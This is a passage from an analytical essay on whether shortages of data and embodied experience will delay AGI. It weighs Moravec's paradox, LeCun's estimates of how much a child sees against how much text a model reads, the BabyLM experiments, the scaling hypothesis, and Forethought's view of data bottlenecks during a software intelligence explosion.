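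The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is unconvinced. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has ever tested whether tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and the reverse. A test would need a fair sample of tasks. Measuring an image's brightness and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both, while predicting hit songs and stock prices is hard for both. AI researchers find such tasks uninteresting and leave them out, so the remaining ones fit the paradox. He also notes that computer vision used to be a standard example of an ability that evolution had made hard to copy. Then, in 2012 and 2013, deep learning made machines much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas before Moravec's book came out, but they still lacked the use of graphics chips.

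That precedent is awkward for the argument about data. Animals have been using their eyes for hundreds of millions of years, yet programs learned to recognise objects from still photographs, without moving among the objects or touching them. Movement itself may be different, because a photograph doesn't record force or balance. But Narayanan warns against taking comfort in this difference, since a breakthrough in robotics could come just as suddenly.

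The implications of Moravec's observation for AGI dates depend on whether reasoning can develop without bodily experience. If it can, machines could do scientific and office work long before they can fold laundry, and a forecaster who counts only cognitive tasks can ignore the missing bodily data. Hubert Dreyfus suspected that it can't, because detached logical thought might grow out of the involved, bodily kind. Narayanan also speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the abilities underlying it. On their view, a lack of bodily experience would eventually limit machines in office work too. Systems that have learned mainly from text now exist, so researchers can test this by seeing how well they reason.

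### Testing the premises

DiSanto's description of machine data fits supervised learning, in which people attach the right answer to every example, such as the word "cat" to a photograph of a cat. It doesn't fit pretraining, where nobody labels the text, or practice in a training environment, where nobody looks at most of the model's attempts. Such methods were already known in 2022, and DiSanto's references include a work on learning to act by watching unlabelled online videos.

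A weaker version of the premise is still true. People no longer inspect each item and decide what it means, but they still shape what machines learn about the world. Writers choose what to write and leave out what every reader already knows, developers choose which pages to keep, and engineers decide which actions in an environment earn a score. How much information is lost this way will vary by skill. In DiSanto's example, a person sticks a pin in a carrot and pulls it out, after which "it had a hole". People know at once that the hole is in the carrot, but DiSanto thought that systems trained only on language would struggle because they lack real-world context. Language models now handle sentences like this easily, so in this case the text contained enough of the context.

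The premise that brains and networks process information alike has little support. DiSanto points out that both absorb data and adjust, and that some researchers have modelled networks on the brain, but the same could be said of many systems that learn at very different speeds. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who also argued that machines lack experience, thought that building a network sufficiently like the brain might be "just too hard". DiSanto also wavers in the conclusion by blaming an "inability to ingest and learn from large amounts of data efficiently", since efficiency is a property of the learner.

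The argument depends heavily on this premise, because without it the gap need not be in the data. A child needs far fewer words than a current model. That may be because the child also takes in so much through the eyes, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues from a count of the data, or because the child's brain is the better learner. Developers need cameras and perhaps robots if the difference is mostly in what the child sees, but a better learning method if it is mostly in the brain. Existing records might be enough for such a method.

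Even if all the premises about data were true, the conclusion would not follow, because two learners can take in very different things and end up with the same skill. The best example is a comparison DiSanto takes from the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Engineers achieved flight by using general principles to build a different sort of machine, not by copying pigeons. DiSanto concludes that AI should have different goals from human intelligence, but aircraft do fly, without feathers or a pigeon's experience. To show that a skill is out of reach, a critic has to name the skill and the missing experience, then show that nothing else could replace that experience. The comparison doesn't prove that such cases never arise, since aircraft still can't do everything a pigeon can, such as land on a twig.

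DiSanto gives no date for AGI and no estimate of how much experience a machine would need. In the 2022 version, DiSanto loosely predicts that AI products will peak and begin to stagnate, at which point it will be evident that raw computing power is too shallow for complex ideas. Four years later, no such peak has come. DiSanto allows in the more careful 2023 abstract that models may keep improving on benchmarks, and instead predicts stagnation in "human-like comprehension." Without a way to measure that comprehension separately from benchmark performance, it is hard to see what result would count against the prediction, and a forecaster can't use it to choose between 2030 and 2050 as the date for AGI.

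DiSanto also accepts that if a machine could experience the world as people do, nothing would stop it from learning as they do. The obstacle is therefore practical, and how long it lasts depends on how soon someone gives machines the right sensors or finds that they don't need them.

### Facts that nobody has observed

A more precise argument about missing data comes from two economists. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, are concerned with what econometricians call identification problems, which are gaps in knowledge that do not shrink as a sample grows. An election poll shows how these work. Total support for a candidate is

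(support among people who answered × share who answered) + (support among people who didn't × share who didn't)

In May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered a US poll backed Donald Trump, but only about 1.3% of those the pollsters contacted had answered. The Trump supporters who answered were therefore about 0.7% of everyone contacted (0.544 × 0.013). The poll contains no information about the other 98.7%, any number of whom could have backed him. So on the data alone, Trump's support was somewhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. A poll a thousand times larger, with the same response rate, would give the same range.

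Pollsters report a single figure because they assume that, within each demographic group, the people who don't answer resemble those who do. A weaker assumption gives a range. If support differs by at most five percentage points between people who answer and people who don't, Trump's support was between 49.5% and 59.3%. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions lead to sharper conclusions that deserve less trust. No amount of computation on the poll's data can show which assumption is right.

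Some facts are missing from the data because nobody could have recorded them. If a patient takes drug A for a year, nobody can observe how that patient would have fared on drug B over the same year. Randomised trials help by making the group on each drug comparable, but patients drop out or don't take their pills. Climate scientists have only one climate history to work from, and several models fit it reasonably well.

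According to Dominitz and Manski, published machine-learning research mostly fills such gaps with generated values, a form of synthetic data. These values can be no better than the assumptions that produced them. (Generated practice problems in mathematics are different, because a computer can check the answers.) Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI methods will be better than people at finding credible assumptions, although they don't rule out that a future approach might be.

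This is a stronger limit than the one DiSanto describes. A plumber already has a feel for a corroded joint, so a machine with the right instruments might acquire it too. But nobody has observed how the patient would have done during a year on drug B, so the limit isn't specific to machines. Dominitz and Manski write that their law applies "both to humans and to machines", and the remedy for both is to get a different kind of data. A pollster can follow up with the people who didn't answer, and so could an AI system. Narayanan likewise suggests that AI may not quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning because it can draw only on the medical knowledge the world has.

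A machine that only matches people doesn't need knowledge that no person has, so this argument is no reason to forecast a later date for AGI. It may matter more to forecasts of transformative AI, such as Cotra's. Part of the economic growth expected from transformative AI would have to come from finding out which drugs work and which products people want, and answering some of those questions requires running a trial and waiting to see how patients respond.

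## Comparing what a child takes in with what a model reads

Yann LeCun has tried to measure the experience that DiSanto only described. LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years before he left in late 2025 and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. AMI is developing "world models", systems that predict what will happen next in the physical world, including the effects of their own actions.

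### The calculation

Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, gives LeCun's 2026 figures, which come from an interview. (Gamble's firm has invested in AMI.) A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second, so the two optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes a second. The total is

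16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

Some reports give the rate as 2 gigabytes a second, which is a thousand times too high. LeCun estimates that the text used to train a large language model also comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. So a small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as there is in the model's training text. LeCun concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text."

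Two years earlier, he had claimed a much bigger gap. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, said that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than a language model. The inputs were different:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Child's total, in bytes | 1.15 × 10^15 | 1.15 × 10^14 |
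| Model's text, in bytes | 2 × 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Child's total ÷ model's text | more than 50 | about 1 |

The lower rate per fibre has better support. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes recordings from nerve cells in a guinea pig's retina, which imply about 875,000 bits a second for the whole retina. Scaled to the million such cells in a human retina, this gives roughly 10^7 bits a second, or a little over a megabyte, for each eye. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checked LeCun's 2024 inputs, found a similar figure and noted that it would cut the child's total by a factor of ten.

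The model's total rose fivefold, probably because LeCun counted about 2.4 times as much text and about twice as many bytes per token. His estimate of the time needed to read the text rose from 170,000 years to 400,000, which implies 2.4 times as much text if he assumed the same reading speed. In 2024 he allowed two bytes per token, enough to store a token's number in a list of 65,536. Storing the letters of a typical English token takes about four.

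Small choices like these change the comparison a lot. In the 2024 slides, a child overtakes a language model after 300 waking hours, which is less than a month. With the 2026 inputs, the child needs nearly 14,000 waking hours, or about three and a half years. Both versions still circulate, and Xie and Alanwar cited the 50-fold figure as recently as September 2026.

LeCun reaches the same conclusion from both versions, but they support it differently. In 2024, he could say that machines had far less data than children. If the totals are about equal, the argument needs another premise, that vision shows things text leaves out. Counting bytes can't establish this, because it measures the amount of data and not what the data covers.

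### Which bytes count

A child's total also depends on where in the nervous system you measure it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) compare the rate at which the senses gather information with the rate at which people act on it. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains how they calculate the first rate. One eye has about 6 million cones, the light receptors used for colour and detail, and each produces about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second. The second rate is only about 10 bits a second, averaged over activities such as typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

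If LeCun's 16,000 hours are multiplied by each rate, the results are very far apart:

| Where the measurement is taken | Rate | Total by age four | Compared with 10^14 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 bits/s | 10^16 bytes | about 100 times as much |
| Both optic nerves | 2 megabytes/s | 10^14 bytes | about the same |
| Behaviour | 10 bits/s | 7 × 10^7 bytes | less than a millionth |

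The 10 bits in the last row count only what affects the outcome of a task. They therefore don't show that a child uses almost none of what it sees, which would seriously weaken LeCun's argument. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about what they will end up doing. A typist who presses a different key produces information in this sense. A baby may learn something about cups by watching one fall off a table, but produces no information in this sense if it does nothing.

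Two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, object that the low figure holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person handles. Xie and Alanwar therefore apply it only to language, reading and deliberate choice. Language models imitate those abilities, so we can infer little from the figure about the physical skills that critics think machines are missing.

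Redundancy is a more serious problem for LeCun's comparison. When a child looks at a parked car for a minute, nearly every moment repeats the one before, but the calculation counts all 120 megabytes. One guess, in the same forum post, is that the real information content is orders of magnitude lower than the raw total. Text is redundant too, though probably much less so, and a fair comparison would compress both the visual data and the text.

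LeCun accepts that vision is redundant. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he replies that it is also dense with information about how the world works. There is good reason to think redundancy helps, because a system that learns by prediction can learn only from data in which some parts help predict others. If a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out at the other end, the later view is partly predictable from the earlier one, and a learner that gets good at predicting it has in effect learned that hidden objects continue to exist. A video with everything predictable removed couldn't teach this. But this shows only that redundant data can be useful. A child who watches a thousand balls roll behind sofas hasn't learned a thousand different things, so the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much there was to learn.

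In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman raised the opposite objection with LeCun, that language is already highly compressed and might contain enough to build a model of the world. Xie and Alanwar note that the word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of one takes a few hundred thousand. LeCun answered, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that language only approximately describes what people perceive and imagine. Somebody who pictures a water bottle turned through 90 degrees isn't using words. LeCun thinks intelligence needs some grounding in reality, but added that this reality could be simulated. If so, a machine might get the experience it lacks without a body or a camera.

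### Blindness and evolution

People who are blind from birth get none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they are as intelligent as anyone else. Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, quotes LeCun's reply that "for blind children, it's touch". LeCun told Fridman that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision and that hearing has a little less.

The available figures don't support this. Xie and Alanwar found only one estimate for touch as a whole, from the 1980s, which puts it at about 10^6 bits a second, a tenth of the figure for vision. The same source puts hearing at about 10^5 bits a second. Over 16,000 hours, touch and hearing would supply a blind child with about 8 × 10^12 bytes, less than a tenth of LeCun's figure for a language model. The estimate for touch is old and rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than ten for the child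 to match the model.

This counts against any argument that intelligence requires a certain quantity of sensory data. It also shows that language can replace a surprising amount of what one sense provides. In research that Xie and Alanwar review, people born blind largely agreed with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals. They differed most on colour, but understood equally well why objects have the colours they do. However, a blind child still handles objects, bumps into furniture and gets picked up, so blind children's learning doesn't show that a learner could manage on text alone.

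Evolution also complicates the comparison, because a child doesn't start from nothing. LeCun agrees, writing with Dupoux and Malik in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) that no animal begins life with a randomly connected network. Animals inherit a nervous system that makes some things easier to learn than others, and a programme of development that starts them on simple input. For example, babies at first see poorly and have little independent control of their muscles, which reduces what they have to learn at once.

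greghb made the same objection to Kokotajlo's example of a human lifetime. If evolution's contribution counts as data, the child has had far more than four years of it. But very little of that data can have reached the child directly. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of the AI industry, points out that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, which also have to describe the rest of the body. A small language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 12 gigabytes. Genes also can't contain the vocabulary of any particular language, since a baby can learn whichever one it hears.

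Evolution therefore seems to have given children a good way of learning and a useful starting structure, but very little stored knowledge. If machines are missing that way of learning or that structure, recording more of the world won't provide it, but engineers might be able to design it.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun notes in his own slides that a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours equal about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube, which suggests that visual data isn't scarce. A developer can easily get that much video, and the difficulty is in learning from it.

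A language model spreads its probabilities over a finite list of tokens, but video has no such list. If you stand a pen upright on your palm and let go, you can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. A system that has to predict every pixel of the next frame will produce a blurry average of all the possibilities. LeCun told Gamble that he had worked on this problem for over 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten. His current approach, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), converts both the present scene and the future one into abstract summaries, then learns to predict the second summary from the first. The summaries can leave out unpredictable details, such as the direction of the fall, while keeping the fact that the pen falls. AMI is betting mainly on this method, although people often cite LeCun's calculation as evidence of a data shortage.

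Watching may not be enough, even with a better method. Dupoux and colleagues distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. Children learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over until something works, not by copying adults. Acting also lets a learner choose what to look at next and helps it separate causes from coincidences, which is hard to do from recordings alone. Current models, by contrast, learn essentially nothing after their release. YouTube can't supply the results of a learner's own actions, so a machine needs a body or a good simulation to get this kind of experience.

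LeCun excludes coding and mathematics from his criticism because he thinks reasoning in those fields is mostly symbol manipulation, though in 2024 his slides still listed mathematics among the things language models were not good for. The exclusion is an important concession to forecasters who expect a software intelligence explosion, because AI research consists largely of code and mathematics. He would probably reply that research also takes planning, which he thinks language models can't do properly.

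Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying in April that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. This rough timeline puts human-level AI after April 2031. He bases it on a guess about how long a new method will take, not on the calculation, and supports it by saying that AI has always turned out to be harder than researchers expected.

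### A child hears far fewer words

A model takes in far more language data than a child does. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates a ceiling of about 105 million words for a child over four years, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, and estimates that the true number is at least ten times lower. Frank (2023) estimates that a child who grows up with little language may hear only about 6 million words by age five, and that even a keen reader will have taken in about 400 million by age 20.

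DeepSeek's larger V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words. That is roughly 240,000 times the upper limit for a four-year-old and 60,000 times Frank's figure for the well-read 20-year-old.

People who emphasise experience explain the gap by what the child already knows. By the time she hears the word "cup", she has seen cups from every side, drunk from them and dropped them, so she only has to attach the word to something familiar. A language model has to work out what a cup is from the words that appear around "cup", which takes a great many sentences. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), a blog post, disputes on similar grounds the claim that a three-year-old learns from less data than a language model. On this view, machines would need far fewer words if they had the other senses.

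*AI Learning Efficiency* instead attributes the problem to how models learn. It argues that the ability to learn is part of intelligence, so a system that needs trillions of tokens isn't generally intelligent, whatever it can do after training. More text wouldn't fix this, but more research on learning methods might.

A forecaster can try to estimate how long it will take to collect or simulate experience, but nobody knows when a better learning method will come. Both explanations could be partly true, since a better learner would also get more out of cameras and microphones.

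### Training machines on a child's data

Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving a machine roughly the input a child gets. If the machine then learns as well as the child, the problem was that machines usually lack such input. If it still does much worse, the learning method is part of the problem.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University did this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that a boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking life in that period. They paired some 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults speaking to him. Their neural network learned to represent pictures and words similarly when they occurred together and differently when they did not.

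In the test, the network had to match a word to one of four pictures from the boy's recordings. It chose correctly about 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67% on the same test. When the pictures showed unfamiliar examples of objects on plain backgrounds, the score of the network trained on the boy's recordings fell to about 35%.

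The first result supports the view that experience matters. A simple learner trained on a tiny share of one child's life nearly matched a model that had seen vastly more images, at least on things in the boy's surroundings. The second result suggests that the learner matters, because a two-year-old who knows his own ball will usually recognise somebody else's. The comparison isn't quite fair to either explanation. The network got only 1% of the boy's experience and couldn't touch or move anything, but it got typed transcripts instead of sound and benefited from the boy's choices about where to point his head.

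BabyLM, an annual competition, applies the same idea to language. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, from sources such as children's books, conversations and speech to children. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was trained in two standard ways, to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. After training on 100 million words, it chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time, close to the human rate of about 89%. It scored about 58% on a test of everyday physical and social knowledge, where guessing gives 50%.

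So a machine can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child might hear, which weakens the claim that the standard approach inherently needs trillions. GPT-BERT's poor grasp of everyday situations is what we would expect if LeCun is right, but a simpler explanation is that it had read very little, since much larger language models have learned a good deal of common sense from text. In 2023 Frank wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of data could at best produce incoherent text, like autocomplete, whereas a child who has heard even less can learn a new board game. GPT-BERT's grammar scores are a clear advance on that, but the grammar tests don't measure anything like learning a board game.

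The 2024 round also had a category for models that learned from pictures as well as words, but no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. If experience were the main thing missing, these models should have benefited. The result doesn't refute LeCun, because still pictures with captions are a very limited substitute for a child's experience, but it does suggest that adding another kind of data achieves little without a good way to learn from it.

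On balance, these experiments better support the explanation based on training method. Changing how a model trains has produced large gains from a fixed number of words, while adding pictures has so far helped little. The organisers also found that entries generally scored higher when they used more computation on the same data. If that holds at larger scales, developers can make up for some missing data with computing power, which AGI forecasts already include.

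## Why scaling researchers think missing data will not stop AI

Researchers who expect AGI soon have four arguments that missing data won't stop AI, and a critic can accept some and reject others. The first is that a large enough model learns about the world itself from records of it. The second is that AI agents can produce their own experience. The third is that AI only has to automate AI research at first, and the fourth is that these automated researchers could design a learner that needs no more data than a person does.

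### Learning about the world from text

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the argument about records soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word, yet it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. It was 117 times larger than its predecessor and used a design from 2018. Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that this suggested intelligence comes from "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" on a huge scale. Researchers wouldn't need to invent a mechanism for each ability, because a larger network with more varied data would develop the abilities by itself as the easiest way to do well on so many different tasks.

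To explain why predicting text should teach a model about more than text, Branwen follows the model's error, measured in bits per character, as it falls during training. At first, the model spreads its guesses evenly over 256 possible characters, so its error is 8 bits. It gets down to about 5 bits by learning how common each letter is, to 3 or 4 by learning which words exist, and below 3 by learning which words occur together. At about 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. People doing the same task get to about 0.7 bits.

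Avoiding the remaining errors takes understanding. One of Branwen's examples is a 73-character sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't connect the name with the pronoun has to guess between "he" and "she". That adds one bit to its prediction error, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Bringing a dead character back ten sentences later adds even less. To keep improving, a model has to stop making these mistakes, and Branwen doesn't see how it could do so without keeping track of who is alive, what freezers do to ice cream and what the guests at a dinner want from one another.

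A model could also memorise its training data. Branwen thinks this works at first, because a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But the internet contains far more sums than that, so the general method eventually predicts better and takes up less space. On this account, a model learns general methods from a large and varied dataset because the dataset is too big to memorise.

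Before GPT-3, Branwen had found this reasoning unconvincing because, although a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, getting close to perfect might take more text than exists. As the Janelle example shows, mistakes that matter a great deal to a reader barely change the model's score, so training corrects them only weakly, and the model may need a great many examples. Branwen's extrapolation doesn't address this problem. It estimates error as 2.57 × *C*^−0.048, where *C* is the computing power used for training, so a thousandfold increase in *C* reduces error by about 28%. The formula has no other variable, so extrapolating from it assumes there will be enough text to go with the computing power, much as Cotra's model did.

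Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, raises a different objection in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He points out that in most jobs, the available text describes the work but doesn't record anybody doing it. He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text a programmer writes is the work itself. Reed thinks this is one reason AI has progressed faster at coding than at other jobs.

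Both can be right, because whether a model can learn a skill from text depends on what traces the skill leaves there. If a chess commentary makes sense only to somebody who can reconstruct the position, a model has to learn some chess to predict it well. An accountant's hunch may lead to an emailed query and later to corrected accounts, and a model that can predict the correction has learned something about the hunch. But if a skill has no effect on any text, a larger model won't learn it from text. The hypothesis allows for other "diverse experiences", such as video and robot recordings, but somebody has to collect them. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that robotics has no public stock of data comparable to the text that language models learned from.

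### Experience that agents make for themselves

David Silver, who used to lead reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, agree with the critics that human records aren't enough. Both specialise in reinforcement learning, in which a machine practises in a training environment and its score is called a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote that developers had used up, or would soon use up, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, and that imitation alone was unlikely to take machines beyond people in many important subjects. They propose that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. As an agent improves, it reaches new situations, so its data improves too, whereas synthetic data made by a fixed method soon becomes too easy for it.

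Scaling researchers' best evidence is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million using a program that checks proofs. People therefore wrote only about 0.1% of the total.

Mathematics has an automatic checker, but most work does not, so Silver and Sutton want agents to take their rewards from what happens in the world. Suppose an AI system proposes a cake recipe. An expert who marks the recipe without baking it can't reward a good idea that she doesn't recognise, so the system never gets much better than she is. Someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty can reward ideas that no expert would have chosen. Exam results, resting heart rates and the strength of a new material could also be used as rewards. If a user asked to get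 fitter, the software would work out which measurements to use.

This would address DiSanto's complaint that machines see only what somebody thought worth putting in a dataset. But some of these rewards are slow to arrive: a proof checker responds almost at once, whereas a policy's effect on carbon dioxide takes years to measure. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier systems of this kind mastered board games and video games but didn't move from simulators with a clear score to open-ended real-world problems. They expect the next ones to do so, because agents can now operate computers and reason about a much wider range of problems.

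Sutton himself criticizes language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*), he said that these models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He also said that they have no goal, so what they say can't be judged right or wrong by its results. Patel suggested that a model could start with imitation and then learn from experience. AlphaProof fits this suggestion because it began with human proofs. Practice in training environments also fits, because a model that never succeeds there learns nothing. Sutton replied that this approach was possible in principle, but that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get stuck with it and lose to those who rely on methods that scale.

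He doesn't think simulated data will fill the gap either. On a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called synthetic data "a big mistake" and argued that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep learning for as long as it operates. His former student Khurram Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. An expert would have to work out what the right data looked like before anyone could generate it. The interviewer objected that several newer self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulators. Javed asked how many engineers had built those simulators and then corrected them each time the cars behaved differently on the road.

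Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company, Keen, to do so. One problem they have to solve is that a network can lose much of what it had learned when it learns from a single new example. Javed thinks developers couldn't add the solution to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch. Silver has also started a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts its value at $5 billion. A forecaster who relies on their argument is therefore counting partly on new methods, and can't assume that current models will reach AGI with more computing power.

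### Starting with AI research

Javed objects to simulators mostly because they require human labour, which AI might be able to supply. This is one attraction of automating AI research first, but many researchers expect that automation to have a much larger effect. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI, and that this could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They thought there might be ways round two obstacles, the months it takes to train a model and the computing power that experiments need. The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argued that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on "undersupported growth assumptions".

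Forethought's essay of 8 September 2026 examines whether data could be the obstacle. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, had defended much the same view in an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Forethought considers the automation of AI research, the software intelligence explosion that would follow inside a data centre, and the learning of other jobs, and expects different shortages in each phase:

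| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining | Developers may have to create data for many parts of the job |
| Software intelligence explosion | No significant shortage | Harder to improve once it exceeds the best human work | Little written about techniques that AI has just invented |
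| Learning other jobs | No lasting shortage | No lasting shortage | Missing at first, then collected quickly |

The explosion starts roughly when a company would progress as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, if those researchers had no AI from after 2020. Because people and AI have different strengths, Forethought guesses that together they might do ten times as much thinking as the people alone. If half of progress comes from thinking and half from computing power, software would improve about three times as fast, since 10^0.5 is about 3.

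Forethought doesn't expect too little data to be a problem during the explosion, because better software gets the same result from less data. Researchers can also test any number of methods on one dataset. However, some improvements work better when models train on more data with more computing power. If software would improve only half as fast without growth in both, Forethought accepts that there might very plausibly be no explosion. It counts this as a shortage of computing power, so the problem doesn't appear in the table.

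Forethought is least optimistic about the first phase, the automation of AI research, which it says was not its focus. It thinks a lack of data could significantly delay this phase. Examples of research taste are scarce, and what models learn in one training environment still transfers only weakly to other work. If that doesn't improve, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of a very varied job. Reed cites the example of Mechanize, which builds such environments and where an engineer typically spends a week correcting one weakness in a model. Peter McIntyre, who runs another such company, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce experts and that hurrying would "just produce slop". Forethought's claim that data won't prevent an explosion therefore mainly concerns what happens after AI can do the research.

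### What happens above human level

One of the two slowdowns that Forethought expects during the explosion comes from what it calls the "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and their existing work. So far, developers have improved their data by removing bad examples and paying for good ones. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better at this than the bankers, their examples won't help. AI would then have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer.

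Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Experts already build environments around problems they couldn't solve themselves. But if better data explains much of the measured progress in algorithms, forecasts that extend that progress past the ceiling, including Forethought's own, overestimate how fast AI will improve.

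The other slowdown would come from techniques that nobody has written about. Current language models learned about the Transformer, the network design they are built on, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people produced. If AI invents a replacement, there will be nothing comparable to learn from. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough for a model that needs many examples to learn. An AI system that matched people on the old techniques might therefore fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write a literature about the new technique, but this would use computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

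Forethought thinks neither slowdown would stop progress from accelerating. In its example, one stage of the explosion takes four months and the next takes one. If missing data made each stage 50% longer, they would take six months and a month and a half, so the second would still be much faster. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

This reasoning depends on the handicap staying about the same from one stage to the next. If each stage would normally take 80% as long as the one before, but the handicap grows by 25% each time, then every stage takes the same time (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and progress doesn't accelerate. Forethought expects a constant handicap because no stage above the ceiling can draw on better human examples. But the handicap might grow if the work keeps getting harder to check as it moves further from anything people understand.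 It might also shrink as AI learns to manage with fewer examples. There is no evidence yet from above the ceiling to show which effect would be larger.

### Designing a better learner

Even after an intelligence explosion, AI wouldn't know how to do most jobs. Forethought expects it to learn them quickly because automated researchers would by then have designed a system that needs no more data than a person to learn the same thing. The human brain shows that such a system is possible, though current language models are a long way from it.

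Forethought sees four ways to close the gap. Researchers might find more efficient ways to train a model from scratch, though Forethought isn't sure these would be enough. They might improve in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from material in its context without changing its weights. This needs far less data than training does, but it works poorly over long periods. Forethought thinks a fix would have to let models store ideas in a form other than words, and might require a change as large as the invention of the Transformer. Researchers might also expand a small amount of real data into a lot of useful synthetic data. If all these fail, they could look for a different approach.

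Such a learner would be developed on mostly digital tasks, so critics doubt it would cope with messier real-world ones. Forethought replies that a learning algorithm can transfer to a new subject even when a trained network can't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The Transformer was first used for text and now works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for life on the savannah but can learn string theory. This distinction is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the idea because today's trained models generalise badly.

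The examples are less convincing, because all three are famous partly for having transferred. Measuring how often learning algorithms transfer would require listing algorithms that worked in one field and counting how many also worked in others. The failures would include Silver and Sutton's game-playing systems, whose successes in simulators didn't carry over to open-ended work. Sutton told Patel that when deep learning does generalise well, it is because researchers tried different designs until they found one that did. If he is right, we can infer little from the successes about whether a new algorithm chosen at random would transfer. But automated researchers could do this kind of trial and error much faster. Forethought suggests that they develop a learner on coding and mathematics, test it on very different digital tasks such as World of Warcraft and government IT systems, add a few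 real-world tasks, and repeat until it transfers well.

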